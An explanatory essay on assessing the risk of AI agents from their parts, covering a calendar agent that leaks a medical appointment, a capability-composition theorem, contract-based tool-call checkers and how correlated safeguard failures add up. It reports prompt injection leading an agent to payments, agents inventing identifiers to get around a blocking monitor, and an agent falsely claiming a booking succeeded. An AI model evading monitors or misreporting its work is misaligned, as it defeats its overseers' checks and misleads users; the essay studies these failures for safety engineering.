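# Compositional risk assessment for AI agents: component, model and system hazards, and the case for end-to-end testing

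## What an agent is made of and the three levels of hazard

An AI agent is a language model that runs inside a loop of ordinary software. The model plans, outputs a request for an action such as reading a file or sending an email, receives the result and continues until the task ends. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and analyse business data. Because an agent acts on files, accounts and other people, it can do damage directly, even when each of its parts has passed its own tests. Compositional risk assessment is the attempt to work out how risky such a system is from the risks of its parts and the way they connect. End-to-end testing is more direct. Testers run the whole agent in a realistic setting, from the request to the final state of the world, and look at what it did. How much compositional assessment can establish without end-to-end testing is an open question,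 and the answer depends on what the parts are.

### One turn of the loop

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is a convenient example because the company has published the agent's code and an account of how it works. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file.

After the user types the request, the harness (the software around the model) builds a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and whether it has network access, the current working directory, and finally the user's request. The harness sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call. Here it returns a call for a command that prints the README. The model cannot run the command, so the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer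 prompt back. This can repeat for hundreds of tool calls, until the model ends the turn by returning a message to the user. The real product of the turn is the edited file, which the message only describes.

The model decides which tool to use next, with what arguments, and when to stop. Planning is mostly text that the model generates about what to do, though Codex also has a tool for writing down a task plan and revising it. Tools let the agent do more than produce text. For memory, the agent relies on the prompt, which has to carry everything that has happened so far because each request to the model is self-contained. When the prompt grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, and the model loses anything that version leaves out. Some agents also keep a store that lasts from one conversation to the next. The harness does the rest, including enforcing any limits.

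Bolin notes that the sandbox Codex puts around commands covers only its own command-line tool, so tools from outside suppliers have to enforce their own limits. Those suppliers can also change the list of available tools in the middle of a conversation. These details matter for safety because a tester who has approved the sandbox has approved only one part of the agent, and the agent's set of tools may have changed since the test.

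Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the record of a run, called its trajectory, from the final state of the world. A booking agent, for example, can finish by announcing that it has booked the flight when the database holds no reservation. The guide also points out that a test of "an agent" always tests the harness and model together.

### A calendar agent that leaks an appointment

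*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller agent, which resolves clashes in a user's calendar after each edit and notifies the people affected. It has three tools: one lists all events with all their details, another changes an event's details, and the third sends an email to a given address.

A user enters an appointment from twelve to one tomorrow for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. The user already has a one-hour work meeting with a colleague, Bob, at twelve. The agent points out the clash and offers to move the meeting to three o'clock, and the user agrees. The agent moves the meeting and emails a notice of the change. The notice includes details of the appointment, so the user's colleagues learn about it.

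No attacker was involved. The listing tool returned every event in full, as described. The update tool made the change the user had approved, and the email tool delivered the text it received. Even the model's behaviour is hard to fault on its own, because people who move a meeting usually say why. The user's consent did not help either, because the user was asked about the new time and not the wording of the email.

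Doshi and colleagues offer the case as an illustration of how such a failure could happen. They did not run the agent many times and count the leaks, so the case does not show how often the failure would occur.

### Hazard, harm, risk and the three levels

People use the words hazard, harm and risk loosely, which causes trouble once a system has many parts. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting of AI researchers and developers in San Francisco, defines a hazard as a source of possible harm and a harm as the bad outcome itself. Risk covers how likely and how severe that outcome is. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, adds that risk depends on the context and on the controls in place.

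For the calendar agent, the hazard is a state of the system in which the model can access both private event details and an email tool, with no safeguard between them. The harm occurs when a colleague reads the notice. The risk depends on facts outside the tools' code, such as how often medical appointments clash with meetings, how badly the disclosure would affect the user, and whether a person checks emails before they are sent. Someone whose calendar contains only public lectures could use the same agent, with the same connections, at almost no risk.

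A hazard's level depends on which test would reveal it. A component-level hazard appears when someone tests one part other than the model on its own against its specification. If the update tool wrote "three o'clock" in the wrong time zone, an ordinary test of that tool would catch the error without the model. A model-level hazard appears when someone tests the model alone, with prompts and no working tools. Examples are invented figures in a medical summary and bias against applicants from a minority group when the model sorts CVs. A system-level hazard, such as the calendar leak, appears only when two or more parts run together.

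A fair objection to that last claim is that a test of the model alone might well expose the problem. Without running any tools, a tester could paste the event list into a chat window, ask for a notice to Bob and see whether the draft mentions the clinic. But to think of this test, the tester must already have in mind the listing tool, the email tool and the person receiving the message. The test would also show only a tendency in the model, because nothing is disclosed to Bob unless the model is connected to a tool that sends the draft. The boundary between model level and system level is therefore somewhat soft, since it depends on which situations the people who write model tests can imagine.

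Hazards can also grow when a model moves from a chat into an agent. In prompt injection, for example, a model follows instructions that somebody has hidden in material it reads. A tester can find this weakness in the model alone, where it produces a strange answer, but in an agent with access to a bank account it can lead to a payment. Ghosh and colleagues describe this kind of escalation and a less obvious route, in which model behaviour that carries no risk in isolation becomes a problem inside a larger workflow. They think this second route is often overlooked. The courteous explanation in the calendar notice is an example of it. Their risk table sorts hazards mainly by where they sit, which differs somewhat from sorting them by test.

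### Why the model has a level of its own

Strictly speaking the model is a component like any other. The reasons for treating it separately are practical, and they are good ones.

A calendar tool has a narrow job and a specification, so a tester knows what a wrong answer looks like. The model is general-purpose, so its makers cannot list every job it will do, and no specification defines the right output for each prompt. The model also usually comes from another organisation. François and colleagues distinguish the builders of models from the developers who assemble systems out of them, and these developers mostly work with models whose training has finished. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), the Codex harness can use any model that supports the same interface. Swapping the model therefore produces a different agent, even if the harness code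 stays the same.

The tests are also separate. Foundation models usually go through extensive checks on prompts and responses before anyone puts them into a workflow, and Ghosh and colleagues call the risks that remain afterwards "residual". This separation reflects two professional traditions, which McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) compare in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Traditional safety engineers work downstream, assessing a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on a given road layout in given weather. People who work on frontier model safety work upstream, asking questions that don't depend on a particular application, such as whether a model could evade human control or would explain how to make a bomb. An agent's builder receives the results of upstream tests but is responsible for what happens when the agent is used.

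In early 2024, researchers disagreed about whether upstream tests can establish safety. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argued that, with a few exceptions, they cannot. In one of their examples, a phishing email has the text of a regular email, and the malicious part is the linked web page or attachment, which the model has no access to. A model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied within two months that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful.

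Cullen's position fits the calendar case better. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about misuse, and they said their argument applied less strongly to accidents. The model in their phishing example lacks the information it would need to refuse, but the calendar agent's model had both the appointment and the recipient in its prompt, so a more discreet model would leak less often. Improving the model would therefore help, but the agent's builder would still have to test the agent to find out whether the model is discreet enough for this job with these tools. System-level testing has since become part of the research agenda, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a heading for "system safety assessment" alongside one for "system evaluations".

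### Two meanings of "emergent"

Writers on agents often call system-level hazards emergent. Ghosh and colleagues describe safety and security as emergent properties of interacting models, tools and data. The word can mean that a hazard is hidden from tests of the separate parts. It can also mean something much stronger, that the hazard is underivable, so nobody could predict it even from full knowledge of the parts and their connections.

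The calendar leak is hidden, but it can be derived without running a language model. Doshi and colleagues wrote a formal model of the tools, the messages that pass between them and the privacy labels on the data. A program that searches such models quickly found a sequence of steps in which private data ends up in an outgoing email. A person can reach the same conclusion by hand from knowing that the listing tool returns everything, that its output goes into the prompt, and that the language model writes the emails.

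The argument for end-to-end testing needs only two premises. The first is that a hazard can escape the tests of every part, which means those tests cannot certify the whole agent. An analysis of the design could fill the gap in principle, but the second premise is that nobody knows enough about the agent to make that analysis complete, so the agent has to be run. The formal search shows that a leak is possible, but whether it happens in one clash out of three or one out of ten thousand depends on the model, which has no specification to reason from. Analysts can also examine only the connections they know about, and the tools of an agent like Codex may change during a run.

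An agent is software, so complete knowledge of the model's weights, the code, the tools, the random draws and the inputs would in principle be enough to predict the outcome of any run. It would therefore be unwise to base the case for end-to-end testing on hazards that cannot be derived even in principle. But the only practical way to do the calculation is to run the agent.

### Where the term comes from

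The phrase "compositional risk assessment" comes from older work on security. Ghosh and colleagues applied it to agents in November 2025, crediting a 2024 technical report by Johannes Viehmann, a researcher at the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS in Berlin. The citation looks like a mistake, because the publication list on Fraunhofer FOKUS's page *Dr. Johannes Viehmann* has no report of that title. Its only 2024 entry covers test procedures for AI components in railways, and the nearest match is ten years older.

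*Towards Integration of Compositional Risk Analysis Using Monte Carlo Simulation* (Viehmann, 2014) defines compositional risk assessment as combining the results of risk analyses for the components of a modular system into a risk picture of the whole, without looking further into the details of the components. The approach appeals because it divides the labour. A large system has parts from many suppliers, and often no single expert could assess all of it.

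The idea predates 2014. Viehmann cites a 2003 paper by Kaiser, Liggesmeyer and Mäckel that brought components into fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a failure back to combinations of causes, and a 2001 paper by Papadopoulos, McDermid and colleagues that did similar work for failure mode and effects analysis, a method for working out how each part can fail and what follows. The most direct predecessor is CORAS, a method that draws threats, weaknesses and unwanted incidents as a graph. Ketil Stølen, one of its developers, also worked on modularity. In *Using Model-Driven Risk Analysis in Component-Based Development*, Brændeland and Stølen write that conventional risk analysis copes badly when an upgraded part interacts with the rest of the system in unforeseen ways.

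Viehmann's procedure is quite concrete. Suppose that an unwanted incident has probability Φ of occurring within a period Δ, and that occurrences are independent. The probability that it occurs at least once between times T1 and T2 is then

P = 1 − (1 − Φ)^((T2 − T1)/Δ)

An incident with a 10% chance of happening each month has about a 72% chance (1 − 0.9^12) of happening within a year. Incidents in one part of the system can trigger incidents in another, and a diagram records these links. A computer simulates the system many times, dividing the time span into small steps. At each step, it draws a random number for each incident to decide whether that incident occurs, then passes the consequences along the links in the diagram. The share of simulations in which an incident is present at the end approximates its probability.

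Viehmann admits that the inputs are largely analysts' guesses. He considers tests of the real system much more reliable but also much more expensive, so he proposes testing selectively. For each incident, the analyst runs the simulation once with the incident's probability set to zero and once with the incident certain to occur whenever its triggers occur. Testing on real components starts with the incidents that change the total risk most, and the results replace the guesses. Viehmann and Werner later built the approach into a tool called RACOMAT. Ghosh and colleagues adopted the idea more than the calculations. They write that system-level risks are composed of component-level ones, but they list modelling the dependencies between attacks and components among the open problems.

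The calendar agent is a difficult case for this method because none of its three tools has an unwanted incident of its own. The simulation therefore has no inputs, and the risks of the parts sum to zero. The calculation includes the leak only if an analyst has thought to link the event details, through the model, to the outgoing email. Viehmann's earlier paper, *Reusing risk analysis results* (2012), states that the probabilities for a complex system follow from those of its components if the analyst models the relations between them correctly. When those relations run through a language model, meeting that condition is nearly all of the difficulty.

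## Theory: when safe parts make an unsafe whole

Viehmann's method can put the risk of the leaky calendar agent at zero. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proved that any method that checks parts one at a time can go wrong in the same way. The three-line proof is correct but less informative about real agents than the title suggests. Computer scientists have long known conditions under which safe parts make a safe whole. A language model does not meet those conditions by itself, so the builder of an agent has to enforce them from outside the model or fall back on probabilities.

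### The theorem

Spera describes a system by its capabilities, such as searching for flights or querying a database, and by rules for how they combine. Together these form a capability hypergraph, which is a finite set of capabilities and a set of arrows between them. An arrow (S, T) means that a system with everything in S also gets everything in T. Unlike an arrow in an ordinary graph, which leads from one capability to another, an arrow in a hypergraph can require several capabilities at once.

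The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is the smallest set that contains A and that no arrow can enlarge. To find it, an analyst starts with A, adds whatever capabilities are reached by arrows whose starting capabilities are all present, and repeats this step until nothing new appears.

Spera's running example is an agent that books a trip to Paris. It starts with two capabilities, parsing the request and looking up the user's profile. Parsing alone unlocks a flight search, a hotel search and a visa check. The profile and the two searches together unlock price optimisation, which together with the visa check unlocks flight booking. After five rounds, the closure contains all twelve capabilities in the model. The last to be added is a discounted bundle, which needs a flight booking, a hotel booking and travel insurance.

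Safety comes in when the analyst marks some capabilities as forbidden. A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. The theorem is that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. The smallest case has three capabilities, u1, u2 and a forbidden f, and a single arrow from u1 and u2 together to f:

cl({u1}) = {u1}

cl({u2}) = {u2}

cl({u1, u2}) = {u1, u2, f}

Neither u1 nor u2 alone triggers the arrow, but a system with both reaches f.

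Suppose that u1 is "can read private files", u2 is "can send mail outside" and f is "can send private files outside". Neither a file reader that can't send anything nor a mail tool that can't access private files can leak them. An agent with both tools can, even though an auditor who examined each tool separately would have had no reason to object to either.

The example depends on an arrow that starts from two capabilities. If every arrow started from just one, any route to f would begin at a single capability, and whichever part had that capability would be unsafe on its own. A test of that part could find the problem. Spera concludes that diagrams with only one-to-one arrows cannot show this kind of failure, unless the analyst adds an artificial node meaning "has both".

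In the same model, removing capabilities from a safe set always leaves a safe set. The unsafe sets can therefore be described by a list of the minimal ones, meaning those that become safe if any one capability is removed. In the small example, the list has one entry, {u1, u2}. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when their pooled capabilities include every capability in at least one entry. An operator who has the list can check a new combination of agents quickly, without running anything. The theorem rules out assessing safety by checking each part in isolation, but it still allows the safety of the whole to be worked out from a description of the parts, provided that the description includes every arrow that matters.

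### How much the theorem adds

Spera grants that the mathematics is old. Logicians knew of the same behaviour in if-then rules in the 1970s, and security researchers have studied for decades how someone can combine harmless permissions into a harmful one. In a companion paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), Spera restates the theorem in a simple rule language for databases, where it reduces to one rule: if p1 and p2, then q. He claims that applying the theorem to AI agents is new, and the application is reasonable because agents combine tools. In *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, a small study with simulated agents, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues found that requests in 10 of 14 office scenarios (71%) produced plans that broke company policy, although every subtask passed its own checks.

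Spera examined 900 recorded tool-use trajectories from two public collections, ToolBench and TaskBench, and found at least one joint dependency in 383 of them (42.6%). A joint dependency is a step that needs the results of several others, as booking the Paris flight needs both a price and a visa check. One-to-one diagrams would therefore misdescribe many ordinary tasks. Spera did not look for forbidden results, so 42.6% is not an estimate of how often combining tools is dangerous, and he writes that it does not show that any safety incident occurred.

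There are also problems with the 42.6% figure itself. In ToolBench, a program inferred the dependencies, and two people checked a tenth of the sample. The paper announces four datasets, but results for two are still pending. The companion paper presents the same 42.6% as a share of sessions in a telecoms deployment with twelve capabilities, a description that does not match the public collections. It also treats the 38.2% rate of "AND-violations" as the rate at which two safe sets together reach something forbidden. In the original paper, an AND-violation occurs when a planner starts a step before all of its inputs are ready, which is a scheduling mistake that may have nothing to do with safety.

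A deeper limitation is that a system in the model never loses a capability once it has it. As Spera puts it, "safety can only be lost, never gained, as capabilities are added". Real safeguards often work by taking a capability away. An agent might lose its access to outside mail as soon as it opens a private file, or a filter might strip names from everything that leaves. The hypergraph could represent such a safeguard only as another capability, which can't make an unsafe set safe. The analyst can delete the dangerous arrow by hand and recompute the closure, and Spera explains how to do this efficiently. But deleting the arrow assumes that the safeguard works, which is what the analyst needed to find out.

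The model also covers only what is possible, not how likely it is. The calendar agent can read private event details and send email, so it counts as unsafe from the moment someone assembles it, whether it leaks daily or has never leaked. The same applies to almost every useful office assistant. Spera leaves a full treatment of arrows that work only with some probability to future research.

Some of the results around the central theorem are wrong. Spera states that the closure has diminishing returns, so that adding a capability to a larger set never gains more than adding it to a smaller one. His own three-capability example refutes this, because adding u2 to an empty set gains only u2, while adding it to {u1} gains both u2 and f. He also states that deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would almost certainly mean that no fast method exists. But the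 check requires only the closure of the set and of each set left after dropping one member, and his own algorithm computes each closure in linear time. The harder problem is listing all the minimal unsafe sets, because there can be an enormous number of them.

Spera, who works at Minerva CQ in California, discloses a provisional patent on the methods. The patent is a reason to treat his claims about the auditing tools' usefulness with some care, especially as the tools' guarantees rest on the results surrounding the proof. It doesn't affect the proof itself, which anyone can check in a minute.

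### Contracts under which parts compose

Spera writes that validating components individually and then composing them gives no formal guarantee of safety, however carefully the components are designed. This is true if the validation ignores what the other components do. Assume-guarantee reasoning is a well-established way to check components separately while taking the others into account. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) credits it to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli and describes it as a central tool of model checking, in which a program searches all the states a system can reach.

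The idea is that each part comes with a contract. The contract names an assumption about the part's surroundings and a guarantee that the part gives as long as the assumption holds. Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), in *Learning to divide and conquer*, write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ for the statement that any system which contains the part M and satisfies the assumption A also has the property P. For two parts, M1 and M2, the simplest rule is:

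Premise: ⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩

Premise: ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A⟩

Conclusion: ⟨true⟩ M1 ‖ M2 ⟨P⟩

The sign ‖ means that the two parts run together, and "true" means that nothing is assumed. M1 has the property P as long as its surroundings behave as A requires, and M2 behaves as A requires whatever its surroundings do. Since M2 always satisfies A, the combined system satisfies A too, and M1's contract then guarantees that the system has P.

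Păsăreanu and colleagues illustrate the rule with a communication channel made of a sender and a receiver. The sender accepts an input, passes it to the receiver and waits for an acknowledgement before accepting the next. The receiver outputs the message and then sends the acknowledgement. The property to prove is that inputs and outputs come in matched pairs, with the input first. For the proof, it is enough to assume that the receiver outputs each message exactly once, after getting it and before acknowledging it. A checker can confirm that the sender works under this assumption without examining the receiver's code, and can separately confirm that the receiver satisfies the assumption.

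Finding the right assumption is the hard part. If it is too strong, M2 will not satisfy it, and if it is too weak, M1 can still break the property. People used to do this by hand. Păsăreanu and colleagues automated it with a learning algorithm that proposes an assumption, runs a model checker on both premises, and uses any counterexample to improve the assumption. For parts with a finite number of states, the procedure always ends by either proving the property or finding a real violation. The researchers report that compositional methods work best when the interfaces between the parts are small.

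In the example of the file reader and the mail tool, the property P is that no private file goes outside. The mail tool sends whatever it receives, so it has P only on the assumption that it never receives private text. The rule then requires a guarantee that the rest of the agent never passes it any. In the three-capability example, no one has checked that guarantee, and it is false, so the rule does not establish that the combined parts have P. The theorem and the rule are therefore compatible, because "neither part can reach f alone" is a weaker finding than the rule's two premises.

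Spera points out that assume-guarantee reasoning checks a fixed arrangement of parts against a property stated in advance, while the closure covers everything that a growing set of capabilities could reach. This difference matters for an agent like Codex, whose tools may change mid-conversation. When a supplier adds a tool, a contract proved for the earlier tools has to be proved again, at least if the new tool can affect the same property.

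### Why a language model has no contract of its own

In the mail example, the part that must provide the guarantee contains the language model. The premise covers every run, including runs with strange inputs and runs in which an attacker wrote some of the text the model reads. Nobody can establish that premise for a current language model, because no specification fixes its output and its interface with the other parts is free text, which is far from a small interface.

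One response is to weaken the contract from "always" to "with probability p", as the position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes. Its example is a care robot that takes instructions through a language model. One layer checks the plan against the caregiver's instructions and the rules of the home, another checks whether the current state of the building allows it, and a third supervises the robot's movements. Each layer's guarantee holds with some probability and serves as the next layer's assumption.

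Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that no one can calculate these probabilities from the design. Testers have to estimate them from recorded runs, and identical instructions can produce different plans. Each step in a run also depends on the steps before it, so the standard statistical formulas, which require independent samples, do not apply directly. When the model changes, testers have to redo the estimates. The contract for the model is therefore a useful summary of test results, but it holds only for situations like those in the tests, and attackers will look for situations the tests did not cover.

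The other response is to require no guarantee from the model and place an ordinary program between it and the tools to check its calls. The guarantee must then come from the model and this checker together. If the checker blocks every call that would break the assumption, the premise holds whatever the model outputs, so the proof needs no facts about the model. This seems to be the most promising way to apply assume-guarantee reasoning to an agent.

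Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, built ContrAgent, a system that checks an agent's tool calls against a contract. In their example of an agent that handles refunds, the contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and guarantees that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. ContrAgent translates the contract into a small state machine that follows the agent's tool calls. Before each call runs, the machine tests facts such as the tool being called, the amount entered and the number of calls so far. It blocks any call that would break the contract in a way no later action could fix. The check uses no language model, so the same run always gets the same verdict. On four benchmarks, Xiao and colleagues found ContrAgent competitive with safeguards that use a language model or a trained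 classifier, and far faster per call. Two of the three researchers work at a company, Sponsio Labs.

A contract of this type could also cover the files and the mail. For example, once the agent has read a private file, it might be barred from sending mail outside for the rest of the session. In temporal logic, a notation for the order of events, this rule is G(read → G ¬send), where G means "from now on, always". The rule takes away a capability, and Spera's model cannot express such a removal. A checker can enforce the rule without understanding the mail, but the rule also blocks harmless mail. Rules about where each piece of information may flow, like those Doshi and colleagues wrote for the calendar agent, can be more precise.

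A checker at the tool boundary can stop a forbidden action but cannot make the agent perform a required one. If the contract requires a reply to every complaint, Xiao and colleagues' state machine can report a missing reply only when the session ends. The guarantee also depends on correct inputs. If the policy service supplies the wrong refund limit, the checker will enforce it. The checker also tests only fields, patterns and counts, so it would probably miss a private fact that the model had paraphrased.

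A set of enforced contracts does not automatically make an agent safe either. Xiao and colleagues check that each contract can be satisfied and look for conflicts between contracts, but describe their work as only a first step towards composing them. To draw conclusions about the whole agent, a builder still has to show that the guarantees on one side of every connection satisfy the assumptions on the other.

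### What is still missing

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety rules for agents. They found no approach that combines soundness, completeness, scalability, rules that mean what people intended, and an agent that still gets its work done. Their list of open problems includes contracts between the segments of a long plan and contracts between agents, both only as directions for research. Two of the systems they reviewed let a developer write separate rules for separate concerns, such as memory and tool use, and then combine them, but neither derives the safety of an agent from contracts for all its parts.

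One reason is that the systems that verify whole plans handle about 5 to 30 actions, whereas a single turn of a coding agent can involve hundreds of tool calls. Methods that verify a workflow in advance also need a fixed diagram of it, but most agents decide what to do as they go. Monitors that check each action as it comes avoid this problem, but they cannot check actions the agent has not yet chosen.

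Another reason is that someone has to write the rules. On one benchmark, GPT-4o translated plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language. Its output was valid in form 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. GPT-4o is an old model and newer ones may well do better, but whenever a rule is wrong, the checker that enforces it will still report no problems.

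Dantas and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of the unsafe actions of customer-service agents, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, the agents often invented customer identifiers to get around it, were blocked again and got stuck. The experiment used two fairly small open-weight models, and no one has repeated it. A different system, Agent-C, had the model generate an acceptable action in place of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. The loss of usefulness may therefore come from blocking actions without offering an alternative, rather than from enforcement itself.

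Dantas and colleagues give their lowest grade of certainty to seven of the nine main claims in the field, mostly because each claim rests on one or two studies in a narrow setting. Their review also has gaps, since one person did the original screening and a later check found ten eligible studies that the original search had missed.

### How small failure rates add up

Where no contract applies, an assessor has to work with probabilities. Suppose that each step of a run has a 1% chance of going wrong in a way that matters, and that the steps are independent. The chance that at least one of 20 steps goes wrong is

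1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

If each step of a task has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in 100 steps is 63%. This is the simplest way in which parts that look safe can make an unsafe whole, and it doesn't require any forbidden combination of steps. A tester who tried one of these steps 100 times would have a 37% chance of seeing no failure, and might reasonably pass it. To keep the chance of any failure in 20 steps below 1%, each step would have to fail less than about once in 2,000 times.

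Redundant safeguards reduce risk, but by less when they tend to miss the same actions. If two filters each miss 10% of harmful actions, and their misses are independent, only 10% × 10% = 1% gets past both. If the second filter instead misses 60% of what the first one missed, 10% × 60% = 6% gets past both, six times as much. Each filter on its own still misses 10%, so testing them separately would not reveal the difference.

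Independence matters far more for the filters than for the steps, as the extreme cases show.

| | Failures never coincide | Failures are independent | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 20 steps fails (1% each) | 20% | 18% | 1% |
| Both filters miss (10% each) | 0% | 1% | 10% |

When every step in a chain must succeed, the chance that the chain fails is at most the sum of the steps' failure rates, which is 20% here. Assuming that failures are independent gives a figure close to that maximum. If failures tend to occur together, the true risk is lower, so an assessor who wrongly assumes independence will usually overestimate it. When filters back each other up, the same mistake makes the system look up to ten times safer than it is.

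Bensalem and colleagues discuss shared failures only for the cautious case, where all three layers of their architecture have to hold. They conclude that assuming independence makes the estimate too pessimistic, which is right for that design. They also give a lower limit on safety that doesn't assume independence, which is the sum of the three probabilities minus 2. If each layer holds 99% of the time, the robot is safe at least 97% of the time. A refined version of this limit, which adds the probabilities that pairs of layers fail together, is wrong precisely when the layers share a cause of failure. For example, if all three layers fail in the same 10% of cases, the refined formula gives a lower limit of 100%, while the true figure is 90%.

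### Why parts built on one model fail together

In engineering, a common-cause failure occurs when several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. Agents are prone to this because builders often use the same language model, or closely related ones, to plan, review the plan and screen the outgoing message. If the model doesn't recognise that a list of appointment times can reveal a medical condition, the planner will include the list and the reviewer will approve it. Giving the reviewer different instructions may help, but the gap in what the model recognises remains.

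Using models from different companies only partly solves this. Bensalem and colleagues note that leading models share much of their training data, and that all the layers receive the same plan. A misleading document in the agent's prompt can therefore mislead every model that reads it.

Adding more filters of the same kind helps less than one might expect. Suppose that about 5.8% of harmful actions are of a type that the underlying model never detects, and that each filter misses about 4.4% of the rest at random. Each filter then misses 10% overall, and two together miss 6%, as in the example above. A third filter on the same model reduces this to 5.8%, and further copies cannot reduce it below that. If the filters' errors were independent, three filters would miss only 0.1%.

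A weaker second filter of a different kind can help more than a stronger one that resembles the first. If the first filter misses 10% of harmful actions and the second independently misses 30%, only 3% get past both. This is a good reason to include at least one safeguard that does not use a language model, such as a fixed limit on payments or a state machine at the tool boundary. An assessor also needs to know how often safeguards fail on the same cases. To measure that, the tester has to send the same harmful actions through all of them and record the misses case by case.

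### When a later part makes up for a faulty one

The 18% figure assumes that every error survives to the end of the run, but a later part often removes it. If a check after each step catches 90% of the errors, and the agent then corrects them, the chance of an uncorrected error falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and from 18% to 2% over 20 steps. The refund agent's model may have a serious fault and propose refunds far above the limit every day, but none of them goes out as long as the checker works and has the right limit. Researchers have also measured such reductions in running agents.

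A system with a faulty part can still be safe, and adding up the faults of the parts can overstate the risk as easily as understate it. The calendar agent leaks private information although none of its tools is faulty, while the refund agent has a bad model but is safe from issuing excessive refunds. To tell these cases apart, an assessor has to trace what happens to an error or a piece of private information after it leaves the part where it started.

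The benefit of a later check also depends on what the agent does after it is blocked. Suppose a monitor stops 94% of unsafe actions, and a blocked agent keeps trying new variants, each with an independent 6% chance of getting past. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.94^10, or 46%. If the agent has to stop and ask a person after three attempts, the chance is 17%.

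## Hazard analysis of a design before anything is run

An assessor can trace some errors and leaks from a description of an agent's parts and their connections before anyone runs it. Engineers used this approach, called hazard analysis, on aircraft and missiles long before language models existed. Their two most common methods start from failures, so they are a poor fit for the calendar agent, in which no part failed. A newer method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from what people could lose and examines how the parts of a system control one another. It finds hazards that tests of the separate parts would miss, but it doesn't show how likely those hazards are.

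### Failure modes and fault trees

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the parts. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, describe the usual steps. The analyst divides the system into components, notes what each one is for, and lists the ways it could fail, with a cause and an effect for each. The analyst then scores every failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and detectability, and multiplies the scores to decide which failures to deal with first. For the calendar agent, the list might begin like this:

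| Part | Failure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Listing tool | Omits an event | The agent misses a clash |
| Update tool | Writes the wrong time | People arrive at the wrong hour |
| Email tool | Uses the wrong address | A stranger reads the notice |

These findings are worthwhile, but none of them covers the leak, because all three tools worked as intended. The remaining component is the model, and an analyst could add a row for "puts private details in a notice", since engineers who apply FMEA to software already count incorrect behaviour as a failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends the method to agents by adding failures in planning, action and tool interfaces.

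But the procedure doesn't lead the analyst to that row. A sentence about the clinic is harmless in a reply to the user but harmful in an email to Bob, so the analyst must already have Bob and the email tool in mind, as must someone testing the model alone. Sulaman and colleagues also point out that an analyst using FMEA considers only one cause of an effect at a time, so it is a poor way to look for combinations of causes.

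Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, starting from one bad outcome, the top event, and tracing back through its immediate causes. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must all be present. The analyst can then read off the tree the smallest combinations of events that produce the outcome. These combinations, called minimal cut sets, closely resemble Spera's minimal unsafe sets.

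Fault trees can therefore handle combinations of conditions. An analyst who starts from "a colleague learns of a medical appointment" can draw an AND gate with five inputs: the calendar contains a private appointment, the appointment clashes with a meeting, the listing tool returns the appointment's details, the model includes them in the notice, and nobody reads the notice before it goes out.

A fault tree is difficult to use here because its inputs are usually failures. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes the approach as "failure-based", and an analyst normally builds each level by looking for what went wrong on the level below. In this case, four of the five inputs are ordinary working conditions, and even the fifth, the model's mention of the appointment, looks like a mistake only to someone who knows who will read the email.

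NASA's notation can represent such cases with the house event, a symbol for something that people normally expect to happen. The handbook also distinguishes failures from faults. If a drawbridge opens because the attendant gave the command at the wrong moment, the bridge has not failed, but its opening is still a fault. By that standard, the email tool's delivery of the notice is a fault.

An analyst can draw the leak as a fault tree only after thinking of it, because the method starts from the top event. NASA also warns that a tree covers only the faults its analyst considers realistic. Adding probabilities would not help much either, because once the four ordinary conditions hold, the chance of a leak is the chance that the model mentions the appointment, which nobody knows.

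### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Safety engineers had seen this problem in other machines. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The vibration from unfolding the legs also triggered the sensors. The software treated this signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) stresses that the vibration was within the design limits, that the sensors passed on the signal as required, and that the computer responded as specified.

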